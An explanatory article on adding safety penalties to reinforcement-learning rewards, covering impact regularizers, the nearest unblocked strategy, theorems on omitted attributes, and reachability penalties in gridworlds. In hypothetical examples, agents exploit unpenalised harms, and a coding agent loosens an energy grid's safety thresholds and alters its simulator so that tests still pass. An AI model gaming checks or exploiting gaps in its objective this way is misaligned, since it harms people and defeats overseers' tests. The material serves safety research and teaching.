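# Adding safety penalties to an AI's task reward, and why the list of penalties stays incomplete

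## What it means to add safety penalties to a task reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Designers choose the score to reflect a job they want done, such as delivering a parcel or answering a question correctly. A safety penalty is an amount they subtract from that score when the software does something unwanted along the way, such as breaking things or wasting energy. The method needs few extra resources and fits easily into existing training set-ups, and developers of both robots and language models use it. Its main weakness is that a penalty covers only what its designer thought to measure.

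### Agents, rewards and policies

The learning system is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes how they interact. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and takes one of the actions available in that state. One step later, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment enters a new state. For a delivery robot, the state might include its own position and the position of every object in the corridor.

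A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) defines it in the usual way, as a mapping from each state to a probability for each available action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a whole run, so a good policy will often incur small losses now for a larger gain later.

The reward is a single number that has to reflect everything the designer cares about. If a run that breaks a vase earns the same total reward as one that leaves it intact, training gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

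### The general formula

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a form that covers most proposals for penalising changes to the environment. Slightly simplified, it is:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, and R_spec is the task reward, the number the designer gives the agent for doing its job, before any safety term. The rest is the penalty term. The baseline, b, is the state that s is compared with, often the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, though that choice has its own problems. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between s and b into a number. It might count broken objects, or the options that the agent's actions have removed. The penalty weight, λ, is zero or more and sets how much each unit of deviation counts against the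 task reward. It also has to convert units, since a deviation in broken objects and a reward in deliveries have no common scale unless someone chooses one.

Lindner and colleagues also split what a designer wants into two parts. The first covers the task, such as delivering a parcel. The second, which they call the environment reward, covers how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task is. The task part is fairly easy to write because the designer built the agent for that task and has been thinking about it, but the environment reward has to cover everything else that could go wrong. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe it as the much larger space of what not to do, and note that people easily forget these preferences because the world already satisfies them.

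Both papers connect this difficulty to the frame problem, a puzzle in artificial intelligence that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), McCarthy described it as the problem of "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two logical formulae, one stating that painting an object changes its colour and the other that moving an object changes its position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved into the garden, the formulae don't imply that it is still blue, because neither rules out that moving it changed its colour. Somebody has to add that moving doesn't change colour, that painting doesn't change position, and so on. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra statements.

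Logicians have more or less solved their version of this problem with a default rule that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. A reward function's default is far less helpful. Any property that no term mentions is worth zero, so the agent can change it without losing reward. An unlisted cost is a harm that people care about but that neither the task reward nor any penalty term measures.

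### A delivery robot and its nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for every step it takes. It can take three routes to the door. On the shortest, it takes 4 steps and knocks over a vase. On another, it takes 5 steps and runs over and damages a power cable. On the third, it takes 6 steps and harms nothing.

| Route | Steps | Task reward | After a charge of 5 for the vase | After charges of 5 for the vase and 5 for the cable |
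|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the vase | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Over the cable | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Clean | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With no penalty, the robot breaks the vase to save one step. After seeing the damage, the designer adds a penalty of 5 for breaking a vase. The robot then avoids the vase but drives over the cable. Raising the vase penalty from 5 to 500 would make no difference, because the cable route still scores 5 and the route that avoids both scores 4.

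The fix can make the outcome worse. Suppose people would rate the damage to the vase at 5 and the damage to the cable at 20. Counting that damage in full, the original behaviour was worth 6 − 5 = 1, and the behaviour after the fix is worth 5 − 20 = −15. A designer who checks only for damage to vases would conclude that the fix had worked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, named this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. The fullest account is the entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* on Arbital, a now archived website about AI alignment. If plan X scores best and the designer adds a penalty that rules it out, the new best plan may well be the one most like X that avoids the penalty. The entry imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty of 100 units for doing that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing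 a drug that isn't on any list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin, and then to an advertising campaign. Each patch works until the AI becomes capable enough to find the next option.

The corridor with three routes does not meet all the preconditions Arbital lists for this. The agent must be searching for whatever leads to its goal, which the robot does. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant neighbours of the forbidden plan, and the designers must lack an exact test of what is valuable in that domain. With three routes, one more penalty completes the list, as the last column of the table shows. A designer could likewise check every square in a game of noughts and crosses. A real building has sockets, pets, wet paint and sleeping people, and a theorem on omitted attributes, proved in a simplified model, suggests how bad the result can get when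 the list leaves some of these out.

A commenter on the entry, addressed there as Paul, accepted most of this but thought it unlikely that anyone would build systems that maximise one thing and exclude some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because they looked "totally doomed" to him. Developers have since built milder versions, and the formula is now in everyday use. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes an outcome reward with deductions for excessive length and penalties for badly formatted output and faulty calls to outside software. These penalties serve efficiency and reliability, and the developers do not offer them as a way to restrain an agent that can outwit its makers. Paul's doubt about that more ambitious use still stands.

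### Charging for change in general

One way to avoid an endless list of penalties is to penalise change itself, whatever form it takes. Amodei, Olah and colleagues brought this idea to a wide audience in machine learning with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water. A designer who foresees this can penalise breaking the vase, they wrote, but it may not be feasible to find and penalise every possible disruption, such as a shorted socket or a damaged wall. An agent whose reward covers only one aspect of its environment may cause major disruption elsewhere for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". They proposed an "impact regularizer", which penalises side effects in general, or a fixed limit on the agent's total impact.

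They also saw how easily this goes wrong. The crudest version penalises how far the world is from its initial state, which would make an agent resist all change, including ordinary events and other people's actions. A better version compares the world with what would have happened had the agent stayed passive, but a robot can cause harm by suddenly going passive while carrying a heavy box.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017; title page dated 2015) develops the same idea for far more powerful systems. It starts from the problem that a list of prohibitions never ends: don't kill anyone, don't imprison people, don't cause a loss of happiness or liberty, and so on, with more clauses needed as the AI's power grows. The paper replaces the list with U = u − μR, where u is the active goal, μ is the penalty weight, and R is the size of the AI's impact compared with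 a world in which it was never turned on.

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's candidates for R describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizes the AI for shifting the probabilities of their values. This is almost the reverse of a list of harms, since hardly any of these quantities matters in itself. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that repeated patching ends "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which is not the same as when the idea is safe. A later review, *Low impact agency* (2023), still listed how to define low impact as an open problem.

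A general measure can also miss the harm that matters. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. Some possible waste products are harmless, like oxygen, and others are toxic. The penalty counts mass but ignores toxicity, so the AI has an incentive to pick a reaction with little waste, even if most of that waste is toxic. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, does not help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic release.

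### A price rather than a limit

The penalty weight sets how much task reward the robot will give up to avoid breaking a vase. At 5 per vase and 1 per step, the robot will break a vase whenever doing so saves more than 5 steps. A hard constraint rules out any policy that breaks a vase, however long the detour. A penalty can have the same effect when the task reward is bounded. If the robot can always decline the job and score 0, and no delivery can earn more than 10, then a penalty above 10 per vase amounts to a ban. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a bounded u because, with an unbounded goal, a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact.

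Armstrong and Levinstein warned against starting with a very high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. The AI could do nothing at a million successive settings and then behave dangerously at the next, with no setting in between at which it is both useful and safe.

The robot example shows how this happens. Suppose the deviation measure counts every object, including the delivered parcel, that ends up changed compared with a robot that stood still. Standing still scores 0. The clean route changes one object and scores 4 − λ, while the vase route changes two and scores 6 − 2λ. (The cable route also changes two and always scores one point less than the vase route.) For any λ between 2 and 4, the robot takes the clean route, as the designer hoped. But if the clean route is lengthened to 8 steps, it scores only 2 − λ. The robot then breaks the vase when λ is below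 3 and stands still when λ is above 3. No value of λ makes the clean route the best choice, but a constraint of "change at most one object" does.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain the general reason in *Position*. A fixed penalty weight λ can reach only those compromises that lie on the outer edge of the trade-off between the goal and the penalised quantity. In the corridor, the halfway point between standing still (0 points, no changes) and breaking the vase (6 points, two changes) is 3 points for one change. The long clean route earns only 2 points for one change, which puts it in a dent in the trade-off curve, so no fixed weight makes it the best choice. In convex problems, roughly those where the curve has no such dents, some λ gives the penalised and constrained problems a shared solution. Training a neural network is rarely convex, and even where the right λ exists,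 nobody knows it in advance.

Ramirez and colleagues tested fixed penalty weights on a small classification task that required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the 70% target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then adjusted the weight automatically during training, raising it while the average was below 70% and lowering it once the average was above. This hit the target for 15 of 20 settings and reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked. They also object to penalties on grounds of accountability, because lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, while loosening a stated limit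 is a visible decision.

They consider a penalty better than a constraint when a quantity is a mild preference or has no natural threshold. Constrained training can also be unstable, and a model that meets a requirement on its training data may violate it on new data. For safety, a constraint has a further limitation: it enforces a harm already on the designer's list more strictly, but does nothing about harms missing from the list. If the designer forbids the robot outright to touch the vase, it still drives over the cable.

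### Three families of penalty

Penalties in current use and research fall into three broad types, only one of which is meant to substitute for the missing environment reward.

- **Changes to the environment.** These penalties charge the agent for altering the world, and the two main approaches in Turner and Multicore, in *Impact Regularization*, do so by protecting either the agent's ability to reach many different states or its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals.
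- **Departure from human-like behaviour.** Here the baseline is a reference policy, often a model trained to imitate human text, and the usual deviation measure is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another; as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, such a penalty bounds how much the policy changes and leaves the direction open.
- **Use of resources.** These penalties charge for energy, effort or length, as when the training of *MiMo-V2.6* marks down correct answers that run too long. According to *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), designers almost always use penalties to discourage high power use and abrupt joint commands, although the robot in that paper earns a bounded reward for the desired behaviour instead.

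## What optimisation does to costs the reward leaves out

In the corridor example, the designer forgot about the power cable, and the robot damaged it. The harm stopped there because the robot had only three routes to choose from and a short job. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent that keeps raising its score for as long as it can, in a world where everything people value draws on the same limited resources. They prove that, under two conditions, leaving even one valued thing out of the reward can make people worse off without limit.

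### A model of a partly written objective

The model represents the world as L numbers, called attributes, one for each thing people care about. A higher number is always better, so a harm is recorded as its opposite, for example as the number of intact vases instead of broken ones. The true reward, which captures everything people want, is a utility function U that increases with each of the L attributes.

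A constraint function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C at or below zero are possible. When C is zero, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value.

Nobody can write down U completely, so the designer picks J of the L attributes, where J < L, and gives the robot a proxy reward that depends only on those. The robot changes the world incrementally, stays within the set of possible states, and in the long run raises the proxy as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how it gets there. The unlisted attributes don't affect the robot's reward, so it gains nothing by protecting them.

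"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Users' attention and screen space are finite, which the model represents by capping the sum of the four squared attributes at 100. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens for every other pair of attributes the designers might have listed. This constraint limits the damage, though, because negative values also have positive squares and count toward the cap, so the system has no reason to push diversity or well-being below zero. With equal weights on the two listed attributes,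 utility ends at about 14, against a best possible 20.

### Why unlisted attributes fall to their floor

Theorem 1 in the paper applies to any proxy that is continuous, increases with each attribute it includes, and omits at least one. If the robot's changes converge to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. It supposes that the world has settled while one unlisted attribute, such as content diversity, is still above its floor. Lowering diversity very slightly leaves the proxy reward unchanged, because the proxy ignores diversity, but it reduces the constraint function, which increases with every attribute. That makes room to raise a listed attribute, such as revenue. Because the constraint function has no jumps, some small increase in revenue will fit. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy reward than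 the old one, so a robot maximising the proxy would not have stopped at the old one.

That alone does not prove any harm. An unlisted attribute may matter little, it may be unable to fall far below its starting level, or the gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the gains never make up for the losses. Full optimisation of any proxy of the kind just described will leave utility at or below any given level, however low, if at least one attribute the proxy leaves out has a low enough floor.

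This holds exactly when the problem meets a condition called compactness. Ignoring the floors, consider all the states that the budget allows and that are worth at least u. For every u, this set must include its edges and must not extend to infinity, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns tend to produce this. People may gladly give up some diversity for revenue at first, but each further unit of revenue is worth less or requires giving up more diversity, and eventually the trade leaves them worse off.

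The other requirement is that the omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way. A vase can break only once, so the attribute "this vase is intact" cannot fall far. The health of a river or the trust between members of a community can fall much further, so leaving it out of the reward can do correspondingly more harm.

The argument for Theorem 2 extends the one for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy reward among all possible states worth at least u. Lowering an unlisted attribute of that state makes it possible to raise a listed one, and the resulting state has a higher proxy reward than any state worth at least u. A robot that moves towards the highest proxy reward must therefore end up in a state worth less than u.

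*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and gives an example where it does none because compactness fails. Two attributes, x and y, can sum to at most 5. Utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of x that the robot gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, however far x falls. The robot reduces x to its minimum, as Theorem 1 requires, and people are better off.

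### A worked example with four attributes

The following numbers are not from the paper. Four attributes start at 0, and utility is their sum. The budget caps the sum of exp(attribute) at 4, the sum's starting value, and no attribute can go below −10. The proxy is the sum of the attributes the designer lists.

| Attributes listed | Floor | Each listed attribute ends at | Each unlisted attribute ends at | Final utility |
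|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1.39 | −10 | −28.6 |
| 2 | −10 | 0.69 | −10 | −18.6 |
| 3 | −10 | 0.29 | −10 | −9.1 |
| 4 | −10 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.12 | −0.5 | −0.13 |

The starting state is the best one available, so any change is a loss. The table shows how large the loss gets. With three attributes listed, the robot gains 0.86 on those three and loses 10 on the fourth. The trade gets worse as it proceeds. Taking the unlisted attribute from −9 to −10 lowers utility by a full unit and raises the proxy by only about 0.00006, but the robot does it because it pursues any increase in the proxy, however small.

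With the floor at −100, listing three attributes would give a result near −99. With the floor at −0.5, the same omission causes a loss of 0.13, which a designer might never notice. All these cases have the same reward and robot, and differ only in how far the forgotten attribute can fall. A designer who forgot the attribute is unlikely to have checked its floor.

### Longer lists and frozen attributes

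A penalty for a named harm adds one attribute to the list, because subtracting 5 points for every broken vase has the same effect on the robot's choices as adding 5 for every intact one. This raises J by one, and both theorems still apply as long as J is smaller than L. Changing the penalty's weight does not help either, since the theorems cover every continuous proxy that rises with its listed attributes. Different weights divide the budget differently among those attributes but leave the unlisted ones at their floors.

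In the four-attribute example, each addition to the list recovers roughly ten points, moving the designer from −28.6 towards 0, so the additions are well worth making. But with only one item missing, the designer still loses 9.1 points. *Why Agent Foundations?* illustrates the process with a story about a Soviet nail factory, better read as a parable than as history. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They switched to rewarding total weight, and it made nails like lumps of steel.

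Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that cannot change any unlisted attribute. Their Proposition 2 shows that this restriction removes the problem. The proxy can be defined as the utility U with every unlisted attribute fixed at its starting value. If the robot only visits states where those attributes have their starting values, the proxy equals U, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility.

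The mathematics takes one line, but the engineering is much harder because the robot has to hold constant many attributes that nobody has written down. A designer who could write them down would have put them in the reward. The usual workaround is to restrict changes to the world as a whole, as Armstrong and Levinstein's general impact penalty attempts to do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite that work and expect the idea to remain difficult to implement robustly. Proposition 2 also requires the unlisted attributes to stay constant, while a penalty only discourages changing them. The designer still has to know how people would trade the listed attributes against each other.

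### Updating the objective as the world changes

Designers usually revisit an objective after setting it, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a human who looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

This guarantees very little on its own. In the worst case, the robot gains a little revenue by destroying a great deal of diversity before the human next looks. The only strategy that rules this out is to switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero (Proposition 3). The paper therefore assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it never disturbs the attributes more than its gain in proxy reward requires. An efficient robot may still sacrifice diversity for revenue, but it does not waste the resources this frees.

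The human also needs to choose the right list. To guide this choice, the paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from raising it slightly, divided by the extra budget this uses. By Theorem 3, if the proxy lists the J most sensitive attributes, then near the current state every efficient change that raises the proxy also raises utility. This is because the robot moves resources from attributes that add less utility per unit of budget to attributes that add more. Eventually this stops being true, because the unlisted attributes become scarce and their sensitivity rises. The human then writes a new list.

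In the four-attribute example, the outcome depends on when the human stops the robot. The attributes start out of balance, at 0.92, −0.69, −0.69 and −0.69, which uses the same budget and gives a utility of −1.16. The human lists the three low attributes in the proxy, and the robot raises them together by lowering the fourth. Utility rises to 0 when all four attributes reach 0, and a human who stops the robot there keeps the whole gain. If nobody intervenes, the robot continues with the same proxy and lowers the fourth attribute to −10, which brings utility down to −9.1.

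For the guarantee to hold, the robot must change the world slowly enough that it stays within the region where the current list works until the next check. The human must also remain free to change the objective or switch the robot off. Under these conditions, repeated updates keep improving matters until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Combining updates with freezing gives a stronger result (Proposition 5). At each step, the human lists only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed. The world then converges to the best possible state, provided that U is concave and C convex, which roughly means that returns diminish and costs do not.

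Neth finds this remedy close to circular. To pick the most sensitive attributes, the human has to measure how much each one currently contributes to utility, including those left off the list because nobody could measure them. Neth prefers the more modest procedure of running the best available proxy, watching whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stopping when they get worse. This offers a weaker guarantee, since things might get worse from the first step, but the human only has to know the direction of change. Even that can be hard to judge, because harm may show up late, and a natural disaster or somebody else's actions may be the cause of a decline.

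This is still the best practical argument in the model for correcting objectives as they are used. If people keep revising the list of penalties, it has to be right only about states near the present one, which they can inspect, rather than about every state the robot will ever bring about.

### How far the theorem reaches

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when a proxy does harm, partly because it does not establish that anyone is worse off. In Neth's example, which meets the condition, utility is x + y, neither attribute can go below 0, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. A robot that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a utility of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at x = 3 and y = 3, where utility was 6, but a gain if it started at x = 2 and y = 2, where utility was 4. In the second case, the floor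 under y prevented the loss that Theorem 2 would predict with a lower floor.

The other complaint is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. If nothing can be worse than zero, then every state the budget allows is worth at least zero, and that set is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Yet proxies can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things get. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that squeezes every value into the range between 0 and 1. This doesn't change how people rank the states or how the robot behaves, but compactness no longer holds. What counts as "unlimited" in the theorem therefore depends on the scale used for utility as well as on the world.

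Neth's replacement is a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some unlisted attribute is above its minimum today and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Given Theorem 1, this implies that fully optimising the proxy ends in a state worse than the present. The condition depends only on how people rank states, so rescaling utility does not affect it. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might do well to accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it.

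In the four-attribute example, Actual Balance holds with the floor at either −10 or −0.5. It correctly predicts a loss in both cases but does not distinguish a loss of 9.1 from one of 0.13. A designer deciding whether a penalty is worth the trouble needs to know the size of the loss as much as its direction, and the size still depends on the floor. Both results also concern only the long run and don't show how soon the decline begins.

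### Proxies that leave nothing out

The theorems also apply only to what Neth calls subset proxies, which use some of the attributes people care about and ignore the others. A designer might instead list every attribute but get the weights wrong, for example by giving equal weight to attributes that deserve unequal weight. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite this objection and prove a result about such proxies, which they call tradeoff proxies.

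Their result applies when the attributes have limits in every direction. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If people rate some state on that frontier very poorly, then there is a proxy that rises with every attribute people value and still leads a powerful enough agent to that state (Theorem 6.1). Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under one possible set of weights, it serves as many meals as it can from the cheapest ingredients, and satisfaction falls to its lowest level.

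Listing an attribute with a poor weight is much better than leaving it out, at least in the four-attribute example. If the designer lists all four but gives the last one half the weight it should have, the loss is 0.16. The loss rises to 1.28 at a tenth of the correct weight and 3.47 at a hundredth, compared with 9.1 when the attribute is left out. The robot stops lowering the last attribute once lowering it further would reduce the proxy reward. So a rough penalty for a known harm gives a good deal of protection, although a sufficiently bad weight can undo it (see Theorem 6.1).

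A separate result in the same paper concerns a proxy that is wrong about a single state. The world has a finite number of states, and people rate each from 0 to 1. Developers test the agent and accept it if its ratings differ from people's on no more than a fraction β of the states. A proxy is catastrophic if, as the agent grows more powerful, the expected value of the outcome to people falls to the lowest possible level. Theorem 4.1 assumes that people do not rate all states equally and rate none of them 1. Under these assumptions, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test as soon as β is large enough to allow one disagreement. One such proxy copies the human ratings but changes the worst state's rating to 1.

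The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. An agent that agrees on the first three outcomes but rates the crash at 1 is wrong about one outcome in four, and it will crash the trains. Larger junctions need a much stricter test of whether the agent agrees with people. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a test that tolerates disagreement on one setting in a thousand would pass an agent that is wrong only about the fatal one.

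Theorem 4.1 shows that such an agent could pass, but not whether training would ever produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. For a related theorem, about worlds that vary continuously, they construct the bad proxy by adding a thin spike at the worst state, and they call the result "not particularly natural". They expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the chance of a bad one, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Learned functions tend to be simple, but turning that tendency into a probability requires further assumptions that nobody has settled.

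Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is stronger in this respect because, provided its conditions hold, it applies to every proxy that omits an attribute, whichever one training produces. The railway result is more useful as a warning about tests. High agreement on sampled states cannot rule out a learned function that rates one-train turns as somewhat bad but makes an exception for the crash. That would be an odd function to learn, since an agent that disliked one-train turns would probably rate two-train turns as worse, but a powerful optimiser will seek out the states its learned function rates highest. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit how hard an agent optimises, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from among the better actions instead of always taking the best.

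### How much a safe objective has to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) put a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences is needed to keep an agent safe. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. The designer fixes such an objective, the proxy reward, in advance, using no knowledge of the environment beyond what people's preferences reveal. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

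Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold set between the performance levels of two kinds of agent. The first knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes, and is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. The second is highly capable but has an arbitrary objective, and is far more dangerous because it might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

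Their Theorem 1 states that an objective that keeps performance at or above the threshold must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

(1/p) × d_KL(Bern(v) ‖ Bern(w))

The safety threshold is v, and w is the average performance of the best arbitrary objective plus half a standard deviation. Bern(v) is a coin that comes up heads with probability v, and d_KL is the KL divergence between the two coins, which grows as w approaches zero. For each outcome, a capable agent has some chance of bringing it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest of these average chances is p.

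Since p is usually tiny, 1/p is huge. A designer cannot describe just one good outcome, because the agent may be unable to reach it. The objective must also include a second choice, a third and so on, until one of them is achievable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might need a list of millions or billions of outcomes, and that each might take terabytes to specify.

Whether the total is achievable depends heavily on the numbers. With illustrative values of v = 0.5 and w = 0.01, the KL divergence is about 2.3 bits, and even if p is one in a billion, the bound is about 290 megabytes, far less than a large training set. The bound reaches terabytes per outcome only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The theorem is sound, but calling the total "prohibitive" depends on an estimate of how rare acceptable outcomes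 are.

It also rests on the assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Under this assumption, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Machine learning works by generalising between similar cases, so a second theorem sorts outcomes into groups that share the same value. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all within reach or all out of reach. If a large group contains many different ways to succeed, the agent is more likely to find one of them, and the bound shrinks.

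Marklund and colleagues imagine a utility company that gives a coding agent control of the software for an energy grid and rewards it for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software keeps passing. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer who has seen a failure like this can normally patch the reward to exclude it, but they think nobody can list all such failures beforehand.

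Their other main result, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. It concerns an agent whose policy must stay close to the harmless, uninformed behaviour described above. The agent maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that behaviour. Because λ multiplies the reward, a smaller λ means a tighter restriction, the opposite of a penalty weight. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ make the agent more useful than an uninformed one, provided that some of the uninformed policies might really be better than others. Weakly favouring the better policies helps, even though an unrestricted agent with the same kind of objective can be disastrous. Earlier experiments with language models had found a similar pattern, with performance rising and then falling as optimisation increased.

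The theorem gives no method for finding a good λ, and restricting an agent means it achieves less than it could have. Marklund and colleagues are therefore also interested in objectives that change during use. A designer can comment on what the agent is doing, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. The researchers leave open whether this would be enough to prevent catastrophe. Another open problem is how far their results apply to present-day models, whose developers stop training early and then deploy them with fixed parameters. Such a model does not explicitly maximise anything once in use, though it may behave as if it did.

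## Penalties for changing the environment in small test worlds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an incomplete reward does no harm if the agent cannot change anything the reward omits. The difficulty is protecting things that nobody has named. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at the AI lab DeepMind approached this by penalizing the agent when an action makes some state of the world harder to reach, whether that state involves a vase, a cable or something the designer never thought of. They tested their penalties in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares, where it is easy to say what the agent should do and check whether it does.

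### Charging for what cannot be undone

Earlier researchers had trained agents to keep a way back to their starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, express this idea through the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum picks out the best policy for getting there. The discount factor, γ, is at most 1 and makes distant states count as less reachable. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, distance stops mattering and R is the probability of ever getting there. The irreversibility penalty, which they call unreachability, is then

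d(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

where the baseline b is the starting state.

They chose a penalty over a ban because some jobs require irreversible actions. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs, so a rule against actions that make it impossible to return to the starting state would forbid it, however much people wanted an omelette.

But the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the robot does something it can't undo. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that breaking an egg therefore gets the same penalty as setting the kitchen on fire. A robot that has to break an egg anyway will already get the maximum penalty, so setting the fire as well doesn't increase it.

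The same failure occurs in one of the 2018 gridworlds, where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can never restore the exact starting position, so agents with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner, just like an agent with no penalty.

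### Relative reachability

The 2018 paper's solution is to look at every state the agent could have reached, instead of only the baseline itself. Relative reachability is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states in the world. For each state x, the formula compares how reachable x would be from the baseline with how reachable it is now. It counts losses, ignores gains, and averages the result over all states.

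A kitchen with five states is small enough to work through by hand. In four of them, the egg is whole or broken and the cupboard is open or closed. The fifth is a burnt kitchen. The robot can open and close the cupboard freely, but it can't mend the egg once it breaks it. It can start a fire from any of the first four states, and after that it can't change anything. The baseline is a whole egg and a closed cupboard, and γ = 1.

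| Current state | States within reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg whole, cupboard open | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Egg broken, cupboard closed | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen burnt | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Breaking the egg puts the two whole-egg states out of reach, so its relative reachability penalty is 2/5 = 0.4. The fire puts four states out of reach, so its penalty is 4/5 = 0.8. Suppose a careful omelette earns 10 points and a hasty one earns 11 but burns the kitchen, and the robot receives the penalty once, at the end. Under unreachability the scores are 10 − λ and 11 − λ, so the hasty omelette scores higher at every λ. Under relative reachability they are 10 − 0.4λ and 11 − 0.8λ, so the careful omelette scores higher once λ is above 2.5, and it is better than not cooking until λ reaches 25.

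When γ is below 1, reversible changes also carry a penalty. For example, opening the cupboard adds a step to the routes to two states, which gives a penalty of 0.038 at γ = 0.9.

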